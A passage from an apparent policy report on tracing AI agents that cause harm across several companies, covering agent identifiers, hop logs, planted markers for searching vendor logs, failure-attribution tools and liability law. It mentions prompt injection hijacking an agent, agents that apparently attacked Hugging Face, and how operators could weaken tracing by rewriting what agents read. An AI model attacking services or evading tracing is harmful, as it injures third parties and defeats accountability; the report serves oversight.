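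Limiting what the credential permits helps more. South and colleagues point out that an agent can do only what its permissions allow, even if someone tricks it. If the bakery's credential covers only fruit up to a set price, an order for gift cards will fail, but an order for overpriced raspberries just under the cap will still go through.

Instance IDs can also limit the damage, since a vendor could suspend the hijacked session without stopping the bakery's other work. Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted company could check an agent's history for signs of prompt injection and add a certificate to its ID. That company would see everything the agent had read and done, which might include the bakery's accounts or customer details. The certificate could also be out of date as soon as the agent opened another web page.

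### Amazon and the agent that looked like a shopper

In the matplotlib case, people could see that an agent was acting but didn't know who was behind it. Amazon had the opposite problem with Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop for its user. Amazon knew whose account was making each purchase, but it complained that the assistant worked inside customers' accounts without identifying itself as an AI agent, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026).

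Perplexity's Comet browser runs on the shopper's own computer. Its assistant sends pictures of the screen to Perplexity's servers and gets back instructions on what to do next, according to *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026). The browser then contacts Amazon from the shopper's machine, as it would if the shopper were clicking.

Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking law, and a similar California law. In March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to keep its assistant out of Amazon accounts while the case continued. On 4 August a federal appeals court lifted that order. That court was the first federal appeals court to consider how the hacking law applies to AI agents, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026).

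The court reasoned that the law applies to whoever accesses a computer, in this case the shopper. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the court's description of the assistant as "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The court also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary users to criminal liability. The ruling is narrow because the court did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds, and it noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service.

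On 10 September the appeals court rejected Amazon's latest request to keep the assistant out of its store (*Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, MediaPost, 2026). Later that month, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Amazon had returned to the district court with an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals judges. Amazon had also blocked Muse, Meta's AI system.

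The dispute shows why voluntary identification may fail. If a store blocks agents that identify themselves, developers have a good reason to disguise their agents as ordinary browsers. Stores have legitimate reasons to want agents identified, such as limiting automated traffic and investigating mistaken orders. But a large store could also use the information to shut out rival shopping services. Developers would be more willing to identify their agents if stores agreed to treat the agents no worse than human shoppers unless they caused specific problems.

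Signed web requests work best when an agent runs on its maker's servers, where the private key is fairly safe. If Perplexity put one shared key in every copy of Comet, somebody could extract it and use it to sign requests from other software. A separate key for each copy would be safer, but it could let websites recognise the same person across different sites.

### Privacy and identities that stay sealed

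That kind of tracking is one of the main objections to agent identifiers. Websites could record an agent's ID much as they use cookies, and a long-running personal agent might reveal its user's shopping habits, health worries and political interests. Chan and colleagues warn that companies might rank users and unfairly refuse some of them, and that governments could force vendors to reveal who is behind an agent. They add that less anonymity can endanger people and discourage whistleblowers. Stolen IDs could also lead to accusations against innocent users, so an ID should never be the only evidence against someone.

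One reply is to require identifiers only where agents can do serious harm. Chan and colleagues suggest requiring them for large financial transactions and for services that contact people, for example by phone or online message. An agent that looks up train times would not need one.

Another option is to reveal less. South and colleagues describe credentials that let a user prove one fact without showing the rest. The bakery could prove that it had authorised an order of up to a certain value without giving the owner's name. An issuer could also give the agent a different identifier for each website, so that websites couldn't combine their records. But then the websites also couldn't tell when the same faulty agent was causing trouble on all of them. They would have to report the trouble to the issuer, which could link the reports to one agent.

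People who run their own models could lose access to services that accept only identifiers from large vendors. Chan and colleagues suggest an automated service like Let's Encrypt, which issues free security certificates to websites. That would keep access open, but such a certificate shows control of a web address without establishing who the owner is, so this approach would suit low-risk uses better than large payments.

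For riskier uses, Chan and colleagues propose a trusted intermediary that knows the operator's identity and reveals it only when somebody has a good reason to ask. They compare it to an internet provider, which can identify a customer for a criminal investigation. The bakery would register once and receive an identifier that meant nothing to outsiders. If the bakery later refused to pay, the wholesaler would send the intermediary the identifier, the order and evidence of its loss. The intermediary could forward the claim to the bakery first and release its name only if it didn't respond.

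This works only if the ordering service passed on the identifier and the intermediary keeps its records safe. A database of who runs which agent would attract hackers and governments. Splitting it among several intermediaries would limit the damage from any one leak, but the wholesaler would then need to know which of them to ask.

The proposal leaves open who may ask for a name and on what grounds. The ITG's rules on grounds for suspicion and subpoenas offer a partial model, but a single standard would not suit every kind of harm. An unpaid invoice and a delivery record might be enough to justify naming a business customer. If the complaint is about something an agent published, the intermediary should usually wait for a court order, because otherwise a company could unmask a whistleblower by claiming harm.

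## Logs and tracing requests for AI agents

An intermediary can forward the wholesaler's claim to the bakery only if the wholesaler can give the intermediary an identifier. In the raspberry order, the wholesaler has only the order from the ordering service. Tracing that order to the bakery requires records of the steps in between, and the companies that handle agents' requests would have to agree on what to record.

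### What each record must contain

A record of one hop needs seven entries:

- the time
- the caller, meaning the person, company or software that sent the request
- the callee, which received it
- the task, as the caller worded it
- the authorisation, such as the account or credential the caller used
- a shared reference number, which stays the same from the owner's instruction to the final order
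- the parent request, meaning the earlier request that led to this one

An investigator can use the parent request to find where to look next. The shared reference number shows that two companies' records belong to the same piece of work, even if a record between them is missing. Software engineers already use both to follow a request from server to server, as in Google's Dapper system, but usually within a single company.

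If every company in the raspberry order had kept such records, they might look like this. The details are invented, and all five records share the reference number RB-7719.

| Request | Time | Caller and callee | Task | Authorisation | Parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:00:00 | Owner to agent runtime | Order twelve trays of raspberries for Friday | Owner's login | None |
| 2 | 09:00:01 | Agent runtime to model vendor | Choose the next step | Bakery's account with the vendor | 1 |
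| 3 | 09:00:06 | Agent runtime to ordering service | Buy 12 trays of raspberries | Bakery's account with the service | 1 |
| 4 | 09:00:08 | Ordering service to wholesaler | Buy 12 of item 0417 | Service's trade account | 3 |
| 5 | 09:00:12 | Agent runtime to model vendor | Read the confirmation and choose the next step | Bakery's account with the vendor | 3 |

The wholesaler starts with request 4, whose parent is request 3. The ordering service looks up request 3 and finds that it came from the bakery's runtime and that its parent is request 1. The bakery's record of request 1 leads to the owner. This trace doesn't require the model vendor, but the vendor's records have the same reference number, so an investigator could ask for the session behind request 5 and check whether the model saw the unusually high total.

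The task entries also show that the order went wrong at request 4. Request 3 still specifies trays, but request 4 gives only a quantity and an item number, and the wholesaler now sells that item in cases of ten.

Suppose the ordering service has deleted its record of request 3. It can confirm it placed the order with the wholesaler, but it no longer knows which customer the order was for, so the trace stops one step short of the bakery. The bakery still has records numbered RB-7719, but the wholesaler has no reason to ask this bakery rather than any other. The ordering service could send the number to all its customers and ask for a match. That might work if it has a few hundred customers and the bakery is willing to come forward.

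In practice, a request can have more than one parent. If the ordering service had combined orders from three bakeries into one purchase, request 4 would have three parents, and a record with space for only one would omit the other two bakeries.

### Measuring how much of a chain survives

Nian and colleagues define two measures of how well a system's records support this kind of search. Both use an action's responsibility chain, which runs from whoever carried out the action back to whoever initiated it. Attribution completeness is the share of actions whose entire chain an auditor can recover. Attribution chain depth is the average number of links the auditor recovers per action.

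The order to the wholesaler has a chain of three links: the ordering service, the bakery's agent and the owner. Suppose there are ten such orders in a month, and the ordering service has lost its records of two. The auditor recovers eight chains in full, and the other two stop after one link. Attribution completeness is 80%, and chain depth is (8 × 3 + 2 × 1) / 10 = 2.6.

Chain depth is easy to misread because it doesn't show how many links the full chain should have. A system that always recovers three links out of six has a depth of 3, which looks better than 2.6, but it never reaches the person who started the task. Both measures also ignore records beyond the first gap. If request 3 is missing, neither counts the bakery's record of request 1, although that record could help an investigator who found it another way, much as isolated records do in the Jäger system for phone calls.

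A log can also be complete in one sense and still lack the information an investigator needs. Nian and colleagues prove that if a rule depends on information that no record contains, nobody can tell from the records whether the system obeyed the rule. If the bakery requires the owner's approval for orders over $500 but its log has no entry for approvals, logging more events of other kinds won't show whether the owner approved an order. In their own example, an agent's email fails a policy check, the agent rewrites it, and a person approves the new version. A log containing only the sent email would omit the failed first attempt.

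Detailed logging need not slow agents down much. A program called Aegis checks each tool request before it runs and writes a signed record of the decision. In a test of 1,000 requests, it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, while a model typically takes between one and 30 seconds to reply. However, Aegis records the software that made the request more reliably than the chain of delegation behind it, and the chain matters most for a trace. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence comes from their own tools.

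A possible fallback for missing logs is to have each agent leave a hidden statistical pattern in the text it writes. In tests with four to six agents, the patterns let an auditor assign 82% to 87% of the text to the right agent. In a test that removed every agent identifier, the method identified the right agent only 22% to 24% of the time. The method would be little use for tracing the raspberry order, because an order for 12 of item 0417 contains hardly any text.

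### Searching the model vendor's logs

Hop records lead investigators from one company to the next. Chocron and colleagues propose a more direct route to the operator's account, through the model vendor. An authority, such as a police force or a website's abuse team, places distinctive content where the agent will read it and records when the agent reads it. The authority then asks vendors to search a short period of their logs for that content. If the content reached the model, the vendor can find the session and the account behind it.

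The simplest marker is a unique string, such as a reference code in a customer-support message. In the tests, searches found every such string that had reached the logs. The greater risk is that the string never reaches them, because many agents shorten or summarise a web page before passing it to the model. Even when an AI model extracted the page's content first, the eight most durable kinds of visible marker each got through more than 60% of the time.

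Exact text may not survive in some settings, for example when software transcribes a phone call. The authority can instead secretly pick five traits from a longer list, such as the caller's mood, the topic and certain habits of speech, and work them into the conversation. The vendor then looks for sessions that contain at least three or four of the five, depending on the setting.

| Setting | Marked sessions found | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched | Wrong matches per 10,000 sessions |
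|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Conversations | 96.4% | 1.5% | 150 |
| Web pages | 96.9% | 10.6% | 1,060 |
| Hacking exercises | 96.4% | 3.6% | 360 |

A match on traits is weak evidence, as the last column shows. A vendor that handled 10,000 conversations during the search period would probably find the right one, along with about 150 wrong ones. A stricter test with nine traits reduced wrong matches to 0.2%, or about 20 in 10,000, but found only 79% of the marked conversations.

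The authority could also repeat the test with new traits while the agent is still active. If errors in the two rounds were independent, two rounds of the original conversation test would leave about two innocent sessions and find the right one 93% of the time. In practice there would probably be more wrong matches, because a long conversation that happens to contain many traits could match both times.

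The accuracy figures also warrant some caution. The conversations were synthetic, and the false-match rate for hacking exercises comes from only 150 sessions. In the web and hacking tests, the marked examples were longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made them easier to find.

A vendor only has to search the sessions in the chosen period, not its whole archive, so the work grows in proportion to the number of those sessions. In tests on 2,000 to 13,000 documents, Chocron and colleagues roughly halved the time that exact-text searches took by searching text in the encoded form that vendors already store. Searching for traits takes more work, because a small AI classifier has to assess every session in the period.

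The method assumes that the vendor hosts the model, keeps logs linked to accounts and answers honestly. It also assumes that the authority can place content where the agent will read it and knows roughly when the agent did so. An operator can weaken the method by deliberately filtering or rewriting what the agent reads, though this often makes the agent perform somewhat worse.

The wholesaler can't plant a marker in an order that has already gone through, but it may not need one, because any sufficiently long string will work if it is unique within the search period. The vendor could search for the wholesaler's confirmation number, for example, if that number reached the bakery's agent. The stolen credentials that linked Hugging Face's investigation to OpenAI's served a similar purpose. Services could easily prepare for future traces by including a long random number in every reply to an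 agent.

### Finding the agent and step that failed

Even with complete records, investigators have to work out what went wrong. Several research groups have tried to automate this by giving software the log of a failed task and having it identify the agent responsible and the step at which the decisive mistake occurred. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that the agent is easier to identify than the step, because one agent may act many times in the same log.

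A common test is the Who&When benchmark, a set of 184 logs of failed tasks labelled by human experts, according to *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026). In the benchmark's original results, cited in *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026), the best methods named the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step only 14.2% of the time.

Newer scores are much higher. Du and Chen reran the benchmark's three basic methods with an open-weight model, and the methods identified the right step between 25.5% and 33.7% of the time. *DeFA* (2026), which connects each step to the earlier steps it relied on and the later ones it affected, reached 52.7%. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports 72.3% accuracy in identifying the right agent and 50.0% in identifying the right step.

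In *ASCon*, Jiang, Ran and colleagues (2026) trained a model that identified 81.0% of the agents and 63.3% of the steps at fault, but on different data. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that software generated the labels in the benchmarks they used, so some labels may be wrong.

Some of these methods' apparent skill may come from the way people label failures. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) compares them with simple rules that never read the log, such as always naming the last step. On the two parts of Who&When, the best simple rules were right 12% and 16% of the time. The best published methods Naagarajan and Streif found were right 28% and 52% of the time, so those methods were getting information from the logs.

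The simple rules did far better on customer-service tasks. On three sets of failures, always naming the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time. In most of these failures the agent had given up, and by convention the label marks the point where it gave up. When Naagarajan and Streif replayed 596 failures, they could confirm a step that made success impossible in 66 of them, or 11.1%.

For the rest, no single action had ruined the task, so there was no decisive step to find. The bakery's agent made a similar mistake when it failed to stop at the unusually high total. An automated tool could help an engineer decide where to start reading the log, but its output alone would be poor evidence of fault. These tools also work from a log of the whole task, whereas the records of the raspberry order are spread across several companies.

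### Signed records and degrees of responsibility

Such tools have to rely on the log being accurate, and they usually identify a single culprit. Du and Chen try to solve both problems with Audita, a system in which every agent signs its messages and lists the earlier messages it is acting on. Audita adds the messages to a record that nobody can alter without leaving evidence.

To assign responsibility, Audita first sets aside messages whose effects never reached the harmful outcome. It then reruns the events with some of the remaining messages changed, to see whether the harm would still have happened. Each cause receives a degree of responsibility

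*ρ* = 1 / (|*X*| + |*W*|),

where |*X*| is the number of messages in the smallest set that must change to prevent the harm, and |*W*| is the number of others that must stay fixed for the change to work.

Suppose two agents each order enough fruit to fill the same depot, so either order alone would cause the problem. Preventing it means changing both orders, so each agent's degree is 1/2. With the raspberry order, either a correct catalogue or an agent that stopped at the high total would alone have prevented the harm, so the ordering service and the bakery's agent each have a degree of 1. These degrees don't have to add up to 1, so they are not shares of the bill.

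Audita separately checks whether each party broke a duty defined in advance. An agent can contribute to harm while following all its rules, or break a rule without affecting the outcome. Du and Chen intend the result to inform human and legal judgment, not to replace it.

They tested Audita on groups of AI agents solving school maths problems, in three sets of 480 runs. They measured error as the total difference between the degrees of responsibility each method reported and the true ones. Audita's average error was 0.159, compared with 0.589 for an AI model acting as a judge and 0.223 for the best alternative. The comparison somewhat favours Audita because the "true" degrees use the same definition of responsibility as Audita.

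In 300 simulated accidents that were nobody's fault, Audita blamed no one. The AI judges blamed somebody every time, even though their instructions allowed them to answer "none". In 450 attempts to frame an innocent party with forged records, the forgeries always succeeded with an unsigned log and never with the signed one.

Audita's guarantees rest on three assumptions that would often fail for agents on the open internet:

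- Investigators can rerun the events exactly. With a vendor-hosted model, they may get only a statistical estimate.
- All communication between the parties goes through the record. When Du and Chen moved 31% of the coordination elsewhere, Audita missed some of the responsibility, though it didn't shift blame to anyone else.
- Nobody steals a signing key.

The computation required also doubles with each additional candidate cause, and the system could handle only about eight within a second. On the Who&When logs, which nobody can rerun, a reduced version of Audita correctly identified 40.8% of the responsible agents and 32.1% of the responsible steps, about as well as the ordinary AI judges. Much of Audita's advantage therefore depends on replaying what happened.

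### A trace request for agents

No method of analysis helps if the companies holding the records refuse to share them. A request system modelled on phone traceback could work as follows.

| Question | Possible rule |
|---|---|
| Who may ask? | An accredited coordinator, on behalf of an affected person or company. Police and regulators keep their existing powers. |
| On what grounds? | A specific act, its approximate time, some evidence of it, and a credible claim of harm |
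| What must the company provide? | The caller, the parent request, and a list of the systems it searched |
| How fast? | Preserve the records at once and answer within 24 hours, or within four hours, weekends included, if the agent is still causing harm |
| Who sees the answer? | The coordinator sees the path. The requester learns where it ended, but gets the operator's name only if the grounds justify it. |
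| What follows silence? | The coordinator publishes the failure to answer and holds the company that accepted the request responsible for finding its source |

A coordinator helps because few victims know how to write a precise request, and few companies can judge whether a stranger's complaint is genuine. The wholesaler would send the coordinator its order record and evidence of the unpaid bill. The coordinator would ask the ordering service for the caller behind request 4, then contact the bakery. If the ordering service had lost its record, the coordinator could send the wholesaler's confirmation number to the large model vendors.

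Such a broad search should use only exact markers. If five vendors each searched 10,000 conversations for a combination of traits, a 1.5% error rate would produce about 750 false matches.

A company that finds no match should state which systems and logs it searched and for what period, so the coordinator can ask about the rest. A "no match" answer can be honest and still wrong, as OpenAI's could have been if it had checked only its customers' sessions.

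The four-hour deadline is for emergencies, since an agent can do a lot of damage in a day. Large vendors could staff a desk around the clock. A small ordering service probably couldn't, but it could use software that automatically preserves the records and identifies the caller.

The weakest part of the design is the penalty for ignoring a tracing request, because nobody can cut an agent's operator off from the open internet the way the FCC can cut a carrier off from the telephone network. The system would therefore be easiest to start in a marketplace or payment network that can expel members who don't respond. Requiring other companies to answer requests would take legislation.

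### What the law already requires

Existing laws require some companies to keep logs or report serious incidents, but these duties cover few of the cases that a trace request would.

| Duty | Who must comply | Trigger | Recipient | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act logging | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Ordinary use of the system | The company keeps the logs, and authorities can request them | Keep for at least six months |
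| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | The developer discovers a critical safety incident | State emergency office | 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of such models | The developer learns of a critical safety incident | State authorities | 72 hours |

The EU law comes closest to providing for trace requests, because it requires providers to give an authority access to their logs in response to a reasoned request. A private victim has no equivalent right under the logging rules. The rules also apply only to uses that the Act classes as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, so they wouldn't cover the bakery's purchasing agent.

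Their starting date is also not fully settled. The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027 for most listed uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Du and Chen describe the logging obligation as already in force, which is true only under the original timetable.

SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both concern severe incidents, such as a developer losing control of a model in a way that causes death or injury. SB 53 requires a developer to alert an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The spoiled raspberries would fall far below either law's threshold, and the Hugging Face break-in might not have qualified either, because it injured nobody.

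Even a much broader reporting duty would not replace trace requests. A developer can report an incident only if it knows that its model was involved. OpenAI took days to discover that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and a reporting period that starts on discovery would not have begun until then. A request from Hugging Face would have given OpenAI a reason to look. The two state laws also do not cover the ordering service, the cloud host and most operators, whose records may be needed to complete a trace, and they require reports to the state but no answer to the victim.

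### Keeping records long enough

Vendors have good reasons to delete conversations quickly, but harm may be discovered months later, as the early probing of Hugging Face was. Logs of that probing would still have existed under a six-month retention period but not under a 30-day one.

One remedy is to keep the hop records much longer than the conversations themselves. If each record is 500 bytes, a company handling a billion requests a day would need about 180 terabytes to store a year of them, which a company of that size could afford. It could delete the full text after a month or two unless it received a trace request. Investigators could still follow the path after a year, but they might not be able to learn what the agent had read.

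### Records that someone has changed

A company that fears blame may be tempted to edit its log. Nian and colleagues rank protection against this on four levels. At the lowest level, anyone with access can change entries unnoticed. The second level prevents deletion and reordering. At the third, each entry contains a fingerprint of the one before it, so an entry that has been changed no longer matches the fingerprint in the next. At the highest level, the entries also have digital signatures, which outsiders can check.

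A company that controls its own signing key could still rewrite and re-sign its entire log. Audita addresses this by regularly publishing a fingerprint of the whole log, so that insurers, regulators and other companies can detect later changes. Signing an old log is much less useful, because somebody may already have altered it. None of these methods stops a company from writing a false entry, but the company at the other end of the hop should have its own record of the same request. If the ordering service claimed it had ordered 12 trays, the wholesaler's copy of request 4 would contradict it.

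### Trade secrets and personal data

The path of an order can reveal who supplies whom, so the ordering service might reasonably worry that the wholesaler would use a trace to approach the bakery directly. The phone system's remedy would work here too. The coordinator would see the whole path, and each company would learn only what it needs to answer the trace request. This makes the coordinator a tempting target for hackers, so it should delete the details of closed cases after a fixed period. A more ambitious solution, which Nian and colleagues list as an open problem, would let several companies reach a joint finding without any of them seeing the complete record.

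Agents' logs also contain far more personal information than call records do. A session may include a customer's address, a medical question or a private letter. Chocron and colleagues would keep the search inside the vendor, so the authority never sees unrelated sessions. But the vendor's staff might have to read the 150 unrelated conversations that matched by chance. They could start by reading only the matching passages. The vendor should not suspend an account or reveal its owner because of a trait match alone. Hop records should describe the task briefly and leave out the conversation.

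Nian and colleagues acknowledge that detailed audit records can conflict with laws that require companies to collect as little personal data as possible. They suggest redaction and access controls but don't show how much a company can remove before the records stop being useful. The seven entries for a hop would be a sensible minimum to test.

### Requests made in bad faith

A competitor could use trace requests to learn about a rival's customers, and a government could use them to identify a critic. Chocron and colleagues propose that vendors accept requests only from authenticated authorities with a legitimate reason, limit the number of requests and keep records for audits. The coordinator could also publish how many requests each organisation makes and suspend organisations that repeatedly submit false claims.

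Vendors would also keep requests confidential from the operator. That makes sense during a fraud investigation, but permanent secrecy would prevent an innocent operator from objecting. The coordinator could delay notice for a fixed period, such as 30 days, and require a court order to extend the delay. If the operator is a bakery with a faulty agent, the coordinator should tell the bakery immediately so that it can stop the agent.

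An authority could misuse a search for traits by claiming to have planted a certain topic and tone in a conversation, when it really wanted a list of everyone who had discussed that topic. To prevent this, the authority could send the coordinator a sealed, time-stamped description of the marker before planting it, and the vendor would run the search only if the request matched the description. For a string that already existed, such as the wholesaler's confirmation number, the requester would have to show that it had issued the number.

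## Who pays when an agent causes harm through several companies

A trace may lead the wholesaler to the bakery, but if the bakery is bankrupt, the wholesaler bears the loss unless the law makes another company in the chain pay. The model vendor and the ordering service are often easier to find than the operator, and usually richer. Whether they should pay depends on the ground of liability, which is the legal reason for making somebody pay.

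### Four grounds of liability

Suppose an agent platform, a company that runs agents for its customers, hosts an agent that floods a shop with false orders.

| Ground | The platform pays if | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Fault, or negligence | It took less care than a reasonable company would have, and this caused the harm | Deciding how much care was reasonable |
| Knowledge | It knew about the false orders, or deliberately avoided finding out, and let them continue | Proving what the company knew |
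| Failure of a set duty | It broke a specific rule, such as a deadline for answering trace requests | A company can follow every rule and still let harm through |
| Strict liability | Its agent caused the harm, however careful the platform was | Careful companies pay too |

A company "should have known" about the orders if a reasonable company in its position would have found out. This makes the standard more like a test of fault than a test of knowledge.

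### Carriers and the dispute over knowledge

Carriers mostly have fixed duties, such as filing in the FCC's database and responding to traceback requests within 24 hours. Their duty to take "reasonable and effective steps" against bad upstream carriers is closer to a fault standard. The FCC says its proposed checks target companies that "no reasonable voice service provider" would serve.

Callers face something close to strict liability. Under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, a person who receives an illegal robocall can claim $500 per call, and a court can triple that if the caller broke the law knowingly. A carrier is generally liable under the Act only if it was closely involved in the calls, or had actual notice of them and did nothing. Similarly, the FTC's telemarketing rule covers companies that give substantial help to an illegal telemarketer only if they know about the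 violations or consciously avoid knowing.

The dispute came to be about what carriers knew, because honest and dishonest carriers can look the same from outside. The FCC describes some carriers as working with fraudsters, some as looking the other way, and some as failing to run proper checks, but all of them carry the same calls. If liability depends on knowledge, carriers in the first group are liable, those in the second are liable only when there is good evidence, and those in the third are not.

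Traceback made it harder for carriers to claim ignorance, because a carrier that receives a request learns that a suspicious call crossed its network. One request proves little about a large carrier. The 329 notices that Avid Telecom allegedly received are much harder to explain away, but no rule sets how many notices a carrier must receive before it can no longer claim ignorance.

A knowledge test can also discourage carriers from monitoring their traffic, since what they learn may make them liable. Rupy supports a bill that would give companies immunity for receiving, sharing and publishing traceback information. That immunity would remove one reason to withhold the information, but it should not stop a court from using a trace as proof that a carrier knew about illegal calls and kept carrying them.

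The FCC's proposed duty to take "affirmative, effective measures" would make what a carrier knew less important. The agency says this would require carriers to prevent all illegal calls. Taken literally, that is close to strict liability, because no carrier can stop every illegal call. But the text of the proposed rule refers only to measures, so a court might still ask whether the carrier's measures were reasonable.

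AI companies would have the same dispute over what counts as knowledge. After the alert of 27 June, before the main Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI's staff knew about unusual network activity but apparently not about any danger to another company. Under a knowledge test, OpenAI's liability would depend on whether knowing about the unusual activity was enough.

### Which AI company could act as the gateway

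Gateway providers are well placed to bear a legal duty because a foreign call normally has to pass through one, and the provider can see who sent the call and refuse it. No company in the chain behind an AI agent has all three advantages.

| Company | What it can see | What it can stop | How an operator can avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model vendor | The customer's account, and the text going in and out of the model | Its own model's replies | Change vendor or self-host |
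| Agent platform | The instruction, tool requests, results and customer | A single task or the whole agent | Run the agent software itself |
| Hosting company | The customer and the amount of traffic, but usually little content | The server, including any lawful services on it | Use its own machines or a foreign host |
| Payment network | The payer, payee and amount | The payment | Pay another way, or do harm that needs no payment |
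| Receiving service | The agent's requests and their effect on the service | Access to that service | Open a new account or go elsewhere |

The agent platform has the most information, because it can compare an instruction with the resulting action. It can also cancel one bad order without closing the customer's account. But the bakery ran its agent on its own computer, so no agent platform handled its order.

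Model vendors are harder to avoid because operators who want the strongest models have few to choose from. But a request to buy twelve trays of raspberries looks harmless to a vendor, and so does much of the text behind a fraud. Vendors are better suited to a duty that begins when somebody reports a specific act. They would then have to find the session, preserve the records and suspend the agent if necessary.

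Payment networks could enforce spending limits. A receiving service should have some duties when it passes an agent's request to somebody else, as the ordering service did. Holding a service responsible for an attack on itself makes less sense. Hosting companies are a last resort, because they see little and can usually act only by shutting down a whole server.

An operator controls only its own part of the chain, so it can't carry out every duty, though putting them all on the operator would be simpler. The bakery could have set a spending limit, but it couldn't have corrected the ordering service's catalogue.

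### The case against gateway duties

Companies that must pay for harm they fail to stop have a reason to block too much. Suppose a platform runs a million tasks a day, of which 100 are harmful. A detector that catches 90% of the harmful tasks and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others would stop 90 harmful tasks and about 5,000 lawful ones. Banks already have this problem. Gan (2026), in *Written Reply To Singapore Parliamentary Questions On The Shared Responsibility Framework*, says that a substantial number of the transactions banks flag turn out to be legitimate.

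Gateway duties also encourage surveillance. A vendor can't look for harmful tasks without examining its customers' private sessions. Governments may then want access to what the vendor finds. In September 2026 Singapore passed a law that lets police order banks and telecom companies to share information and disable suspected scam accounts. Members of Parliament worried that innocent people would lose access to their accounts, according to CNA's *Police get powers to order banks, telcos to share info* (2026).

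Another objection is that compliance favours large companies, which can spread the cost of a round-the-clock safety team over millions of customers. If small platforms close or sell to larger ones, operators will have fewer choices and the remaining vendors will hold more of everyone's data.

Finally, strict duties may push operators towards self-hosted models, just as effective tracing may. Careful users may also switch if safety filters block their lawful work, as happened to Hugging Face.

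These objections apply more strongly to a duty to inspect everything and pay for every miss than to a duty to act on a credible report, which requires no general monitoring and affects few innocent customers. Even that narrower duty would not cover a self-hosted agent, so services that agents contact would still need their own limits.

### How existing law treats an agent's mistakes

Under agency law, a person who appoints an agent, such as an employee or broker, is bound by what the agent does with that person's permission. An AI agent is not an agent in this sense. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US law, says that a computer program can be neither an agent nor a principal. The law generally treats software as a tool of whoever uses it.

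The user can still be bound by a contract the agent makes. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which every US state except New York has adopted, automated systems can form a contract even if nobody reviewed what they did. The bakery therefore can't cancel an order merely because no employee saw it.

Companies have tried to blame the software. After Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about refunds, the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay about C$812. Some US states have ruled out similar arguments by statute. Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation or argue that somebody else was partly to blame. Since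 2024, a narrower Utah law has stopped companies from blaming generative AI for breaches of the state's consumer protection rules.

A claimant could sue other companies in the chain for negligence, but would have to show that the company owed a duty of care, breached it and caused the loss. US courts also often refuse negligence claims for purely financial losses between parties with no contract or special relationship, so a wholesaler that lost money on an order could have trouble suing a model vendor it had never dealt with.

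A contract claim may be easier for the wholesaler. The ordering service bought twelve cases of raspberries on its own trade account, so the wholesaler can probably claim the price from it. The ordering service would then have to recover the money from the bakery, but the service's outdated catalogue would weaken that claim. If the bakery sued its model vendor, the vendor would probably point to a clause limiting its liability.

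### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive of 2024 makes manufacturers strictly liable for harm caused by defective products, and it explicitly counts software, including AI systems, as a product. The victim must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

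Makers of defective components can also be liable, and they could include a vendor whose model is part of someone else's agent. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them. The rules don't cover free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds it into a commercial product is still responsible for that product.

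The Directive also helps victims who can't see inside an AI system. Once a victim has shown that the claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court must presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

- The manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm.
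- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary use.

A court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the victim shows that they are likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

One provision closely resembles traceback. If the victim can't identify a manufacturer or importer in the EU, a distributor must name one, or name its own supplier, within a month of being asked. A distributor that doesn't answer becomes liable. This gives every seller a reason to keep records of where its products came from, without a regulator having to remove anyone from a register.

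But the Directive would not help the wholesaler. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or lost data. The Directive excludes property and data used only for professional purposes, as well as purely financial losses. The teacher might have a claim if a defect made her personal agent delete her family photos, but she would need another law if it sent her savings to the fake bank.

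The European Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have made fault-based claims easier to prove. In February 2025 it said it planned to withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. National law therefore still governs most financial losses caused by agents.

### Strict liability, insurance and operator responsibility

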